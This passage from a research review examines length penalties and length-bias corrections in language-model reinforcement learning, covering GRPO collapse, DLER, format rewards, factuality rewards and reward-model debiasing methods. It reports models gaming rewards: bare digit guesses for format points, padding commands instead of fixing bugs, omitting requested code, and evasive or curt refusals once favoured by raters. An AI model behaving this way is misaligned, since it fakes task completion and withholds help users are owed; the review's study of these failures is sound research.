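| 200 | −0.007 | −0.0002 | 1.14 |
| 2,000 | −0.073 | −0.0024 | 0.42 |
| 4,000 | −0.146 | −0.0049 | −0.38 |
| 6,000 | −0.220 | −0.0073 | −1.18 |

The length penalty gives the 200-token answer the highest reward in the group, so the update makes giving up early more likely. Without the penalty, all four answers would earn 0 and the group would have no effect on the policy. Reducing the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.01 changes nothing, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which cancels out the reduction.

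In a group with both correct and wrong answers, most of the spread in reward comes from the gap between 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A length penalty with a small weight then has only a small effect, though it still pushes wrong answers to be shorter. Groups with no correct answer are rare except on hard problems. If each of 16 attempts has a 20% chance of success, all of them fail about 2.8% of the time. With a 70% chance, this almost never happens.

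In GRPO, the advantages in failed groups don't shrink as the answers approach the same length. Lee and colleagues argue that they can grow without limit, but under GRPO's formula no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.75.

### Runs that ended in collapse

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps with different rewards. In five runs, correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. Three of these runs also had a length term for wrong answers, weighted at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the MATH-500 test problems and used 5,553 tokens on average. The table shows how accuracy and average length changed.

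| Length term for wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| None, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| Weight 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| Weight 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| Weight 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. One of the two runs that rewarded brevity only in correct answers also collapsed. The outputs still averaged hundreds of tokens, but they were too short for the model to solve many problems it had solved before.

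Training with the uniform penalty of 0.3 × ℓ/L also ended in collapse. At step 400, the run still looked successful, with 41% fewer tokens and a drop of only two points in accuracy. By step 1,200, the outputs averaged 561 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 68.0%. The model solved none of the AIME 2025 problems, down from 30% before training.

The paper attributes the collapses to the length term applied to wrong answers, but its formulas don't fully support this. For the three runs in the table, the printed term is −β(1 − ℓ/L), where β is the weight. This penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of the paper's explanation. Two published methods also collapsed, though as printed, one penalises short wrong answers most and the other gives every wrong answer −1. Only the uniform penalty clearly rewards wrong answers for being short. The formulas may be misprinted, but if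 they are right, something else caused most of these collapses.

The bonus for short correct answers is an obvious possible cause of the collapses, because all five runs in the table had it. Four of them collapsed, and the fifth was one of the two without a length term for wrong answers. If the bonus alone had made four runs collapse at random, the fifth would still have been one of those two 40% of the time. The paper's overall count is more lopsided, with all eight runs that had a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsing, compared with one of the six others. However, these add up to 14 runs, while the paper describes 11 configurations. The experiments are good evidence that prolonged pressure for brevity can ruin a small model, but weaker evidence about which part of the reward is responsible.

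Lee and colleagues' remedy leaves the length of wrong answers out of the reward. It also judges brevity relative to the length of recent correct answers and reduces the bonus for brevity when accuracy drops. The trained model solved 88.4% of MATH-500 problems using 2,134 tokens on average, but its accuracy on the hardest level fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Training on correctness alone also shortened outputs, by 26%, without lowering overall accuracy.

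### Shortcuts without a collapse

Researchers who trained the larger Qwen3-4B with the sigmoid reward described above saw no collapse, even after reducing its output to about 15% of the original length. Their reward was zero for wrong answers, and they left out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. Most of their runs also lasted only about 100 steps, while the collapses in Lee and colleagues' runs became visible only after step 400.

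The penalty seemed to encourage shortcuts. The researchers gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with a = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. When prompted to work step by step, it went back to checking every word, so it had kept the ability but changed its usual approach. Part of the drop could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 100 attempts, or to reinforcement learning in general, since the original model had not had any.

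The researchers also asked the model to move one part of a program into a separate function and return the complete code. On two tasks, the version with the most heavily shortened answers often stopped before later sections that it only had to copy. Performance recovered when the researchers reordered the program so that a later section also needed a change. The model was therefore omitting code that required no thought, even though it had been asked for the whole program.

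Shortening a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily shorten its answers to users. In 100 ordinary chat requests, an LLM judge found almost no difference in how often the model and a version trained without the penalty gave too little or too much information.

### Penalties that leave short answers alone

A hard limit is the simplest length penalty. The model earns no reward if its output runs past the limit, and length doesn't affect the reward below it. A wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. Earlier attempts to train with hard limits often lowered accuracy. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue in *DLER* that the training algorithm caused the drop, not the penalty.

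Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens. At the start, all 16 attempts earned 0 on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they ran past the limit. Later, all 16 attempts were correct on about 40% of the problems. Without DLER's full set of changes, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues think the model had adapted too closely to easy problems. It is less clear how this happened, because training doesn't directly favour short answers when all 16 attempts at a problem earn the same reward.

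DLER combines the hard limit with three changes to the training:

- It divides by the spread of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. This raised accuracy by about three percentage points at a similar length.
- It lets each update increase the probability of rare words by more than usual. These include "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a check or a new approach.
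- It discards problems on which all the attempts fail or all succeed, and samples others to replace them.

With the full recipe, output length fell quickly and then rose again as the model learned to use the length available to it. Across five mathematics and science benchmarks, the average length fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on all five. The number of reasoning steps in wrong answers to AIME 2024 problems fell from 736 to 131. The recipe worked less well on an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Blending some of the changes back into the original model restored the accuracy and kept most of the reduction in length.

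When Liu and colleagues combined their training changes with more complicated penalties, the penalties mostly traded accuracy against length instead of improving both. They conclude that the algorithm matters more than the penalty, whereas Lee and colleagues blame the reward. The two views are compatible because a tiny length penalty does the most damage through the division within each group, which DLER replaces, and in groups where every attempt fails, which DLER discards.

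*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), an account by a reasoning model's developers, describes a softer version of the limit. The penalty begins near the maximum length and grows steadily. For correct answers, it is weaker on problems the model rarely solves, so the model can reason for longer on hard ones. Wrong answers also lose reward near the limit, at a fixed rate, and outputs that hit the limit without finishing always get the full penalty. A 200-token wrong answer gets no more reward than a 2,000-token one if both are well below the limit.

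### Format rewards that a few digits can satisfy

Outputs can also shrink without any length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO drove response length nearly to zero. The researchers kept length stable by combining a length penalty with a reward for useful reasoning steps. When they removed only the penalty, responses grew without limit.

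Rewards for formatting can have a similar effect. Developers often add them when training small models, which would otherwise rarely receive a reward because they seldom get an answer right. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained three models with up to a billion parameters on school mathematics. They rewarded correct answers, responses that contained a whole number, and responses that followed a fixed layout.

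Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 points for a whole number, whether or not it is correct. If a small model's worked solutions are correct 20% of the time and give a whole number 40% of the time, they earn 0.4 points on average. A bare guess such as "7" earns at least 0.5 because it is always a whole number. The reward is working as written, but guessing earns more until the model gets much better at mathematics.

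During training, Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses became drastically shorter until they contained little except digits. The reward for whole numbers rose sharply, while correctness declined. In other runs, a reward based on length instead made responses grow to the maximum length.

Format rewards don't always push a model to say too little. Averaged over three runs each, the same kind of training raised Llama3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 26.3% to 36.2%, but lowered Falcon3-1B's from 32.9% to 10.9%. Falcon quickly learned to earn the format rewards but made no progress on correctness. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by also rewarding answers for resembling past successes and for differing from past failures, which gave the models something to learn from besides format.

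### Four-token outputs when almost nothing succeeds

A policy can't learn much from a reward it almost never earns, and it may get worse as training continues. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. The model could run commands and edit files, and it earned a reward of 1 if the program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. It could solve very few of the roughly 280 tasks.

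Within about 30 steps, the outputs shrank to around four tokens. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, so it was writing almost the same thing every time. The training program kept running without crashing.

Four-token outputs scored no higher than any other failure, so GRPO wouldn't have favored them. This counts against Verma's interpretation that the model retreated to a short, safe output because it couldn't succeed. The collapse probably started with the few groups that contained a success, or with random changes that nothing in the training corrected. The run had no penalty for drifting from the original model and no reward for varied output. With only one run, we can't tell which of these mattered most.

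Verma then tried one group of changes at a time. Limiting the updates that reduce variety and penalising drift from the original model kept the next run from collapsing. Later versions gave partial credit for activity, including output length, the number of commands and the size of the edits. The final version stayed stable for 146 steps and wrote full-length outputs, but only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Rewarding activity prevented the very short outputs, but the model learned to produce more activity instead of fixing bugs.

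### Factual precision

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. A model can raise it by learning more facts or by making fewer claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that writing one correct fact is much easier than writing 50 without a mistake, though both answers have perfect precision.

These researchers, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions that call for detailed replies. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked for evidence on the web. Their reward has three parts:

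reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preferred

F is the number of claims that the evidence supports, and T is the total number of claims. The first part measures precision and the second rewards detail. In the third, "Preferred" is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise, which should discourage irrelevant facts. λ and μ weight the second and third parts.

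Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also greatly affects short answers, as these examples show.

| Supported claims | Ordinary precision | First part of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the answer makes no claims | Undefined | 0 |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.88 |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 0.98 |

An answer with a single, correct claim has higher ordinary precision than one with 45 correct claims out of 50, but it scores much lower under this reward. The precision term therefore rewards some detail even when λ is 0. However, it gives no credit for admitting ignorance, since an answer with no claims scores 0, the same as a page of false claims.

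Chen and colleagues tested different combinations and averaged the results over six question sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
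| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims in the table rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 because the model made far fewer unsupported ones. These results don't match the warning in the paper's introduction that a reward for factuality alone produces much shorter, less detailed answers. The extra 1 in the formula may be why the answers kept their detail, but the researchers didn't test the reward without it.

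The low win rates point to a different problem, which is that some of the added facts were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying that he was an immigration lawyer and then listing facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this worse, and rewarding relevance brought the win rate back above 50%. The paper's main model is trained with rewards for precision and relevance, with no weight on detail.

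An earlier stage of the same project gives better evidence that selecting for precision can reduce detail. The researchers had the original model write ten answers to each question, then fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The fine-tuning also taught the model to reason before answering, which may explain some of the drop.

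Chen and colleagues trained another version on preference pairs whose two answers differed in length by no more than 10%. Without this restriction, the model learned to write much shorter answers. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false claims. All the questions called for detailed replies, so the project doesn't show how such rewards would affect a model's answers to questions that need only one word.

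### Evasive refusals

Harmlessness ratings once also pushed models to say too little. Annotators saw two replies to a dangerous or offensive request and chose the less harmful one. A reply such as "I can't answer that" could cause almost no harm, so annotators could safely choose it even when a fuller answer could have explained the objection or offered useful help.

In 2022, Anthropic reported that models trained on its human ratings often gave evasive replies to sensitive questions, and that its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In later comparisons, it told raters to prefer thoughtful harmless replies to evasive ones. HH-RLHF still shows the older preference for refusing harmful requests. These findings reflect the instructions and raters of that period, and developers have since changed both.

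A length penalty may also encourage curt refusals. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B with the sigmoid reward tested it and two other models on 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. With the penalty, all three refused bluntly more often and explained their refusals less often, while the share of requests they agreed to help with changed only slightly. The training had rewarded brevity only in correct answers to mathematics problems, so the preference for short replies had carried over to refusals.

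## How can length be corrected without creating the opposite error?

A length correction should remove the credit a reward model gives for extra words while keeping the credit it gives for their content. Most published methods estimate how much scores depend on length, then remove the whole effect. This usually makes trained policies less wordy, but it can overcorrect: in one experiment, a corrected reward model led a policy to write answers more than a third shorter than before training. Methods that adjust the correction to the question or dataset have done better, though mostly in tests run by their developers.

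### A worked example

Suppose a detailed answer of 220 words scores 2.0 and a terse answer of 20 words scores 0.6. Across many other answers, scores rise by an average of 0.01 per word. By that estimate, the 200 extra words add 2.0 points to the detailed answer's score. Subtracting those points leaves the detailed answer with 0.0, so the terse answer leads by 0.6. The detailed answer's predicted win rate falls from 80% to about 35%.

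The new ranking is right if the longer answer's extra words were padding and wrong if the question needed them. The calculation can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the number of words.

A developer could subtract part of the effect instead. Removing half of it would leave the detailed answer ahead by 0.4, and the order would change only if the developer removed more than 70%. But no single percentage suits both padding and useful detail.

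The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per word or character from every score. The same amount works badly across reward models because their scores have different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of eight reward models, then used each one to rank language models. The subtraction had no effect on Eurus-RM-7B's rankings. It made InternLM2-7B's rankings worse, lowering their correlation with the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking from 0.89 to 0.72.

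### Balancing the training data

Developers can also remove the link between length and preference before training. They group preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each group, they keep equal numbers of pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter one. If the longer answer won 300 pairs in a group and the shorter one won 200, they discard 100 of the 300. Length then no longer predicts the label, so relying on it doesn't reduce the training loss.

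This method needs no change to the reward model, but it throws away data. It also balances the dataset as a whole, rather than each question. If people had good reason to choose the longer answer on some questions, balancing discards part of that evidence too.

### Separate scores for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the data and changed the reward model. They gave it two final layers, or heads, that each produce a score from the same internal state. They trained both heads together on preference pairs, with extra loss terms that pushed one head's scores to correlate with length and the other's not to. They then discarded the length head and trained the policy on the quality head alone.

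The language models that judge the resulting policies may also favour long answers, so Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best results at each average length. At the same length, policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. This was true even though the researchers searched more settings for the ordinary reward model, including length penalties and limits on the reward. Length penalties helped, but less than ODIN did.

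### Subtracting a locally fitted effect

Huang and colleagues' own method corrects scores after a reward model has produced them, so it needs no retraining. It starts with a collection of scored answers and estimates the usual score at each length. The corrected gap between answers A and B is:

corrected gap = (r_A − r_B) − (r̂(ℓ_A) − r̂(ℓ_B))

Here r is an answer's score, ℓ is its length in characters, and r̂(ℓ) is the estimated score for an answer of that length. One version of the method estimates r̂(ℓ) as the average score of answers of similar length. The main version fits a straight line around each length, giving more weight to answers closer to that length. The slope can therefore differ between short and long answers. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

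In tests on 33 reward models, the main version of the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Five of the models got worse, by at most about one point. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to label preference pairs and trained policies on those pairs. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B with the FsfairX reward model.

| Scores used for training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
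|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.9% | 1,967 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 |
| Minus 0.001 per character | 50.0% | 1,989 |
| Minus the locally fitted effect | 51.4% | 1,867 |

The simple penalty also produced most of the improvement over the original scores, which suggests that, for this reward model, correcting for length at all mattered more than doing it precisely.

The method assumes that, on average, long answers are no better than short ones. If they are better because they contain more useful information, subtracting r̂ removes credit they deserve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a setting that subtracts only part of the effect, but the developer still has to decide how much.

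Estimating r̂ across many prompts at once creates another problem. Fein and colleagues found that pooled scores can rise with length much more steeply than the scores of answers to the same prompt. A correction based on pooled scores can therefore be too large for comparing two answers to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues found evidence of this when they applied the method to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within each prompt, however, all four newer models had a negative correlation after the correction, and in three of them it was stronger than before. On GSM8K, the correlations within each problem were positive in all five models after the correction, and those of the four newer models had grown. The same correction therefore pushed the newer models toward shorter answers on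 AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K.

A plausible reason for the difference is that hard mathematics problems tend to get long solutions with low scores. Pooled scores would then fall as length increases, and removing that trend would raise the scores of longer solutions. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Fitting a curve during training

FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learns the shape of the length effect while the reward model is still in training. Its developers start with an ordinary reward model and the small network that predicts its scores from length alone, whose curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattens. They then train the reward model further to agree with human choices while moving its scores away from the curve:

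loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

The second term is the size of the correlation, ρ, between the reward model's scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the curve is updated as the reward model changes.

The curve matters most for short answers. A single slope for all lengths will be too shallow below 100 tokens and too steep above that. Subtracting it would leave the original error partly uncorrected, with short answers still scored too low, and would create the opposite error by penalising long answers for length that had not raised their scores.

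The table shows how often three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B agreed with people.

| Reward model | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

FiMi-RM came closest to treating the two kinds of pair alike, with almost no change in overall accuracy. When it picked the best of eight answers, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 179 tokens to 123, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 62.9% to 66.7%. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. ODIN mostly shifted the choice toward medium-length answers, while FiMi-RM picked more short ones.

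The second term in the loss compares answers to different prompts, so FiMi-RM may share the pooling problem. The gains in length-controlled win rate suggest that any overcorrection was mild on these prompts.

### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues don't use a count of words or tokens at all. They work with h, the list of numbers that makes up the reward model's internal state at the end of an answer. They average h over verbose correct solutions and again over concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, which separates verbose from concise solutions. The corrected state is:

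h′ = h − (p · h)p

p · h measures how far the state h points in the verbose direction p. Removing the part of h that lies in that direction gives h′. For example, if h is (3, 1) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 1). The reward model calculates its score from h′ instead of h.

Removing p can correct a bias either for or against verbosity, whereas a penalty per word always favours shorter answers. It therefore helped both the older DeBERTa model and most of the newer reward models that penalise verbosity in mathematics. On RewardBench 2, it lowered DeBERTa's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 but slightly raised Skywork-Llama-8B's, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

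The researchers then used the models to pick the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. Fein and colleagues report that their method did better than Huang and colleagues' calibration on both measures. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers that tested the calibration, so an independent comparison would be useful.

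A single direction may not work for every task. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers built a new direction from 293 prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. The method also removes whatever else differs between verbose and concise solutions, which could include useful explanation.

### Evidence of overcorrection

Bu and colleagues compared data balancing and ODIN using reward models trained on WebGPT. They divided the test pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer and measured how often each reward model disagreed with that choice. They also used each reward model to train a policy whose answers averaged 198 tokens before training.

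| Reward model | Wrong when people chose the longer answer | Wrong when people chose the shorter answer | Policy's average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Data balancing | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive method | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Both existing corrections more than doubled the failures on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Even a perfect correction would cause some increase, because an ordinary reward model gets many of these pairs right only by favouring length.

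Other results are stronger evidence that the corrections went too far. Both corrected models were wrong more often when people chose the longer answer than when they chose the shorter one, which reverses the original bias. Both also agreed with people less often overall. The policy trained after data balancing wrote answers 37% shorter than before training. GPT-4o judged that policy worse than the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 45% of comparisons and better in 25%. GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers, which would make the shorter ones look worse than they were.

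ODIN overcorrected in this test, but in the *Bias Fitting* experiments, which used different data and base models, it raised failures on pairs with a longer chosen answer only slightly, from 19% to between 21% and 23%. How far a correction goes seems to depend on the data and settings as well as the method.

### Restoring length where the question calls for it

The last row of the table is Bu and colleagues' own method, adaptive length bias mitigation. Like ODIN, it separates a quality score from a length score. Instead of discarding the length score, it adds some of it back:

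reward = quality score + w × length score

A third head takes the prompt as input and outputs w, the weight given to length for that question. It learns w from the same preference pairs as the other heads.

In the worked example, suppose the quality scores are 0.0 for the detailed answer and 0.6 for the terse one, while the length score favours the detailed answer by 2.0. For a question that calls for explanation, the length weight w might be 0.8, and the detailed answer would score 1.0 higher overall. For a simple question of fact, w might be 0.1, and the terse answer would score 0.4 higher. The detailed answer ranks first only when w is above 0.3.

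The adaptive model matched 63.2% of human choices, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary one. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the adaptive model's policy won 37% and lost 28% against the ordinary model's policy, even though the ordinary policy wrote longer answers. ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%. It did well on questions where people had chosen the shorter answer and badly on the others, while the adaptive model's policy came out ahead on both.

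The adaptive method's advantage over an ordinary reward model is less certain than its advantage over the other corrections. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, it matched human judgments slightly less often than the ordinary model (63.3% against 64.5%), though more often than data balancing or ODIN. The same was true with Vicuna-13B.

Because w depends only on the prompt, a padded answer and a detailed one of the same length receive about the same credit for length. The quality score must distinguish between them. The method also learns from votes, so if people mistakenly favour long answers to some kind of question, w will reproduce the mistake.

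### When one bias replaces another

A correction can shorten answers and still make them worse in another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They used three values of λ, with four runs each. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

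| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Answers became only 17% shorter, but accuracy on trivia questions fell by 15 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop. Training without a penalty didn't affect confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

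Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. The choice of reward model may have made this worse, because in Fein and colleagues' tests the same Skywork model scored hedged answers much lower than direct ones and already penalised padded mathematics solutions. But the length-penalty experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room for reasoning.

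Rewarding short replies might also make a model more likely to side with the user. The researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and prompt. However, the length penalty had no significant effect on siding with the user in the GRPO runs.

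The table sorts the possible outcomes of a correction by how a policy trained with it compares with one trained without it. "Other features" are traits, such as confidence, that don't in themselves make an answer better.

| Change in true quality | Other features unchanged | Other features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Substitution |
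| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reliably show whether training will lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases, one for each outcome, with the same reward model, correction and test answers. Only the policy's starting point differs, so every possible score on the test set is identical in all four cases, even one based on a perfect measure of quality. The test can miss the difference because it covers only existing answers, and training leads the policy to write new ones.

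They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a policy or pick the best of several answers, then measuring quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user. They also advise repeating this with at least two starting models. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough to confirm a clean success.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

Liu and colleagues designed BIASREDUCER to correct several biases at once: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery or agreement, and emoji. The method first learns which patterns in the reward model's internal state correspond to each feature, using both natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites. For length, the rewrites make the same answer longer or shorter.

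It then edits w, the weights that turn the internal state into a score:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

C is the direction in which the internal state tends to move as the feature increases, and λ is the strength of the edit. (The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) With λ = 1, the edit is equivalent to removing the direction C from the internal state, as Fein and colleagues do with p. For each feature, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.

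For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies one or more edits. The method requires answers and their scores but no human labels. With 200 examples, it chose the same edits as with the full dataset 97% of the time.

The version that combines edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. Further training with an existing method for making reward models more robust reached only 56.8% on RM-Bench and 37.6% on Arena-StyleConflict.

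These two benchmarks are poor tests for overcorrection because reward models that favour shorter or plainer answers score higher on both. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict.

Training policies gave more reassuring results. Training with the original RM-Mistral-7B reward model made Qwen3-4B's answers about a fifth longer but almost no better. With the edited reward model, they averaged 285 words, only 11 more than before training, and Claude Sonnet 5's rating of their quality rose from 4.24 to 4.53 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B's answers were about as good with the edited reward model as with the original (4.01 against 4.02), and contained less unnecessary text and less flattery. Neither policy's answers became much shorter than before training.

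The ranking step finds the features that influence scores most, but a strong influence may be justified. On a dataset of questions that need long explanations, scores should vary with length, and the method might remove that effect. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but it is based on the original preference data, not the new dataset.

### One-word and blank replies

None of the main experiments on these methods tested one-word or blank replies separately. The table shows what the researchers used instead and why each correction might go wrong on very short replies. The last column is an inference from how the methods work.

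| Method | Answers in the main tests | Possible problem with very short replies |
|---|---|---|
| Data balancing | Policies averaging 125 tokens | Few such replies in the data to balance |
| ODIN | Policies averaging roughly 200 to 280 tokens | The quality score has to extrapolate |
| Locally fitted effect | Policies averaging about 1,800 characters | The estimate relies on much longer answers |
| FiMi-RM | Chosen answers averaging about 125 tokens | Few examples at the far left of the curve |
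| Removing a length direction | Solutions of about 171 and 477 words | A bare answer may differ from a concise solution in other ways |
| Adaptive method | Policies averaging 228 tokens | w is the same for a blank and a good short answer |
| BIASREDUCER | Policies averaging about 290 words | The rewrites may not cover blanks |

Methods that correct for length alone are especially likely to overrate blank replies. In the worked example, a blank is 220 words shorter than the detailed answer, so the correction raises its score by 2.2 points relative to that answer. A blank that scored −0.1, which is 2.1 points behind the detailed answer, would end up 0.1 points ahead. Short replies may score badly on average because many of them contain no answer. If so, a correction that treats their low scores as bias will remove a deserved penalty.

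Developers could avoid this by checking for content first and giving every blank a fixed low score that the correction doesn't change. Zouhar and colleagues recommend a similar rule for translation metrics. One-word replies are harder to handle because some are complete answers. A rule based on length would reject "Paris" along with a stray "Solution".
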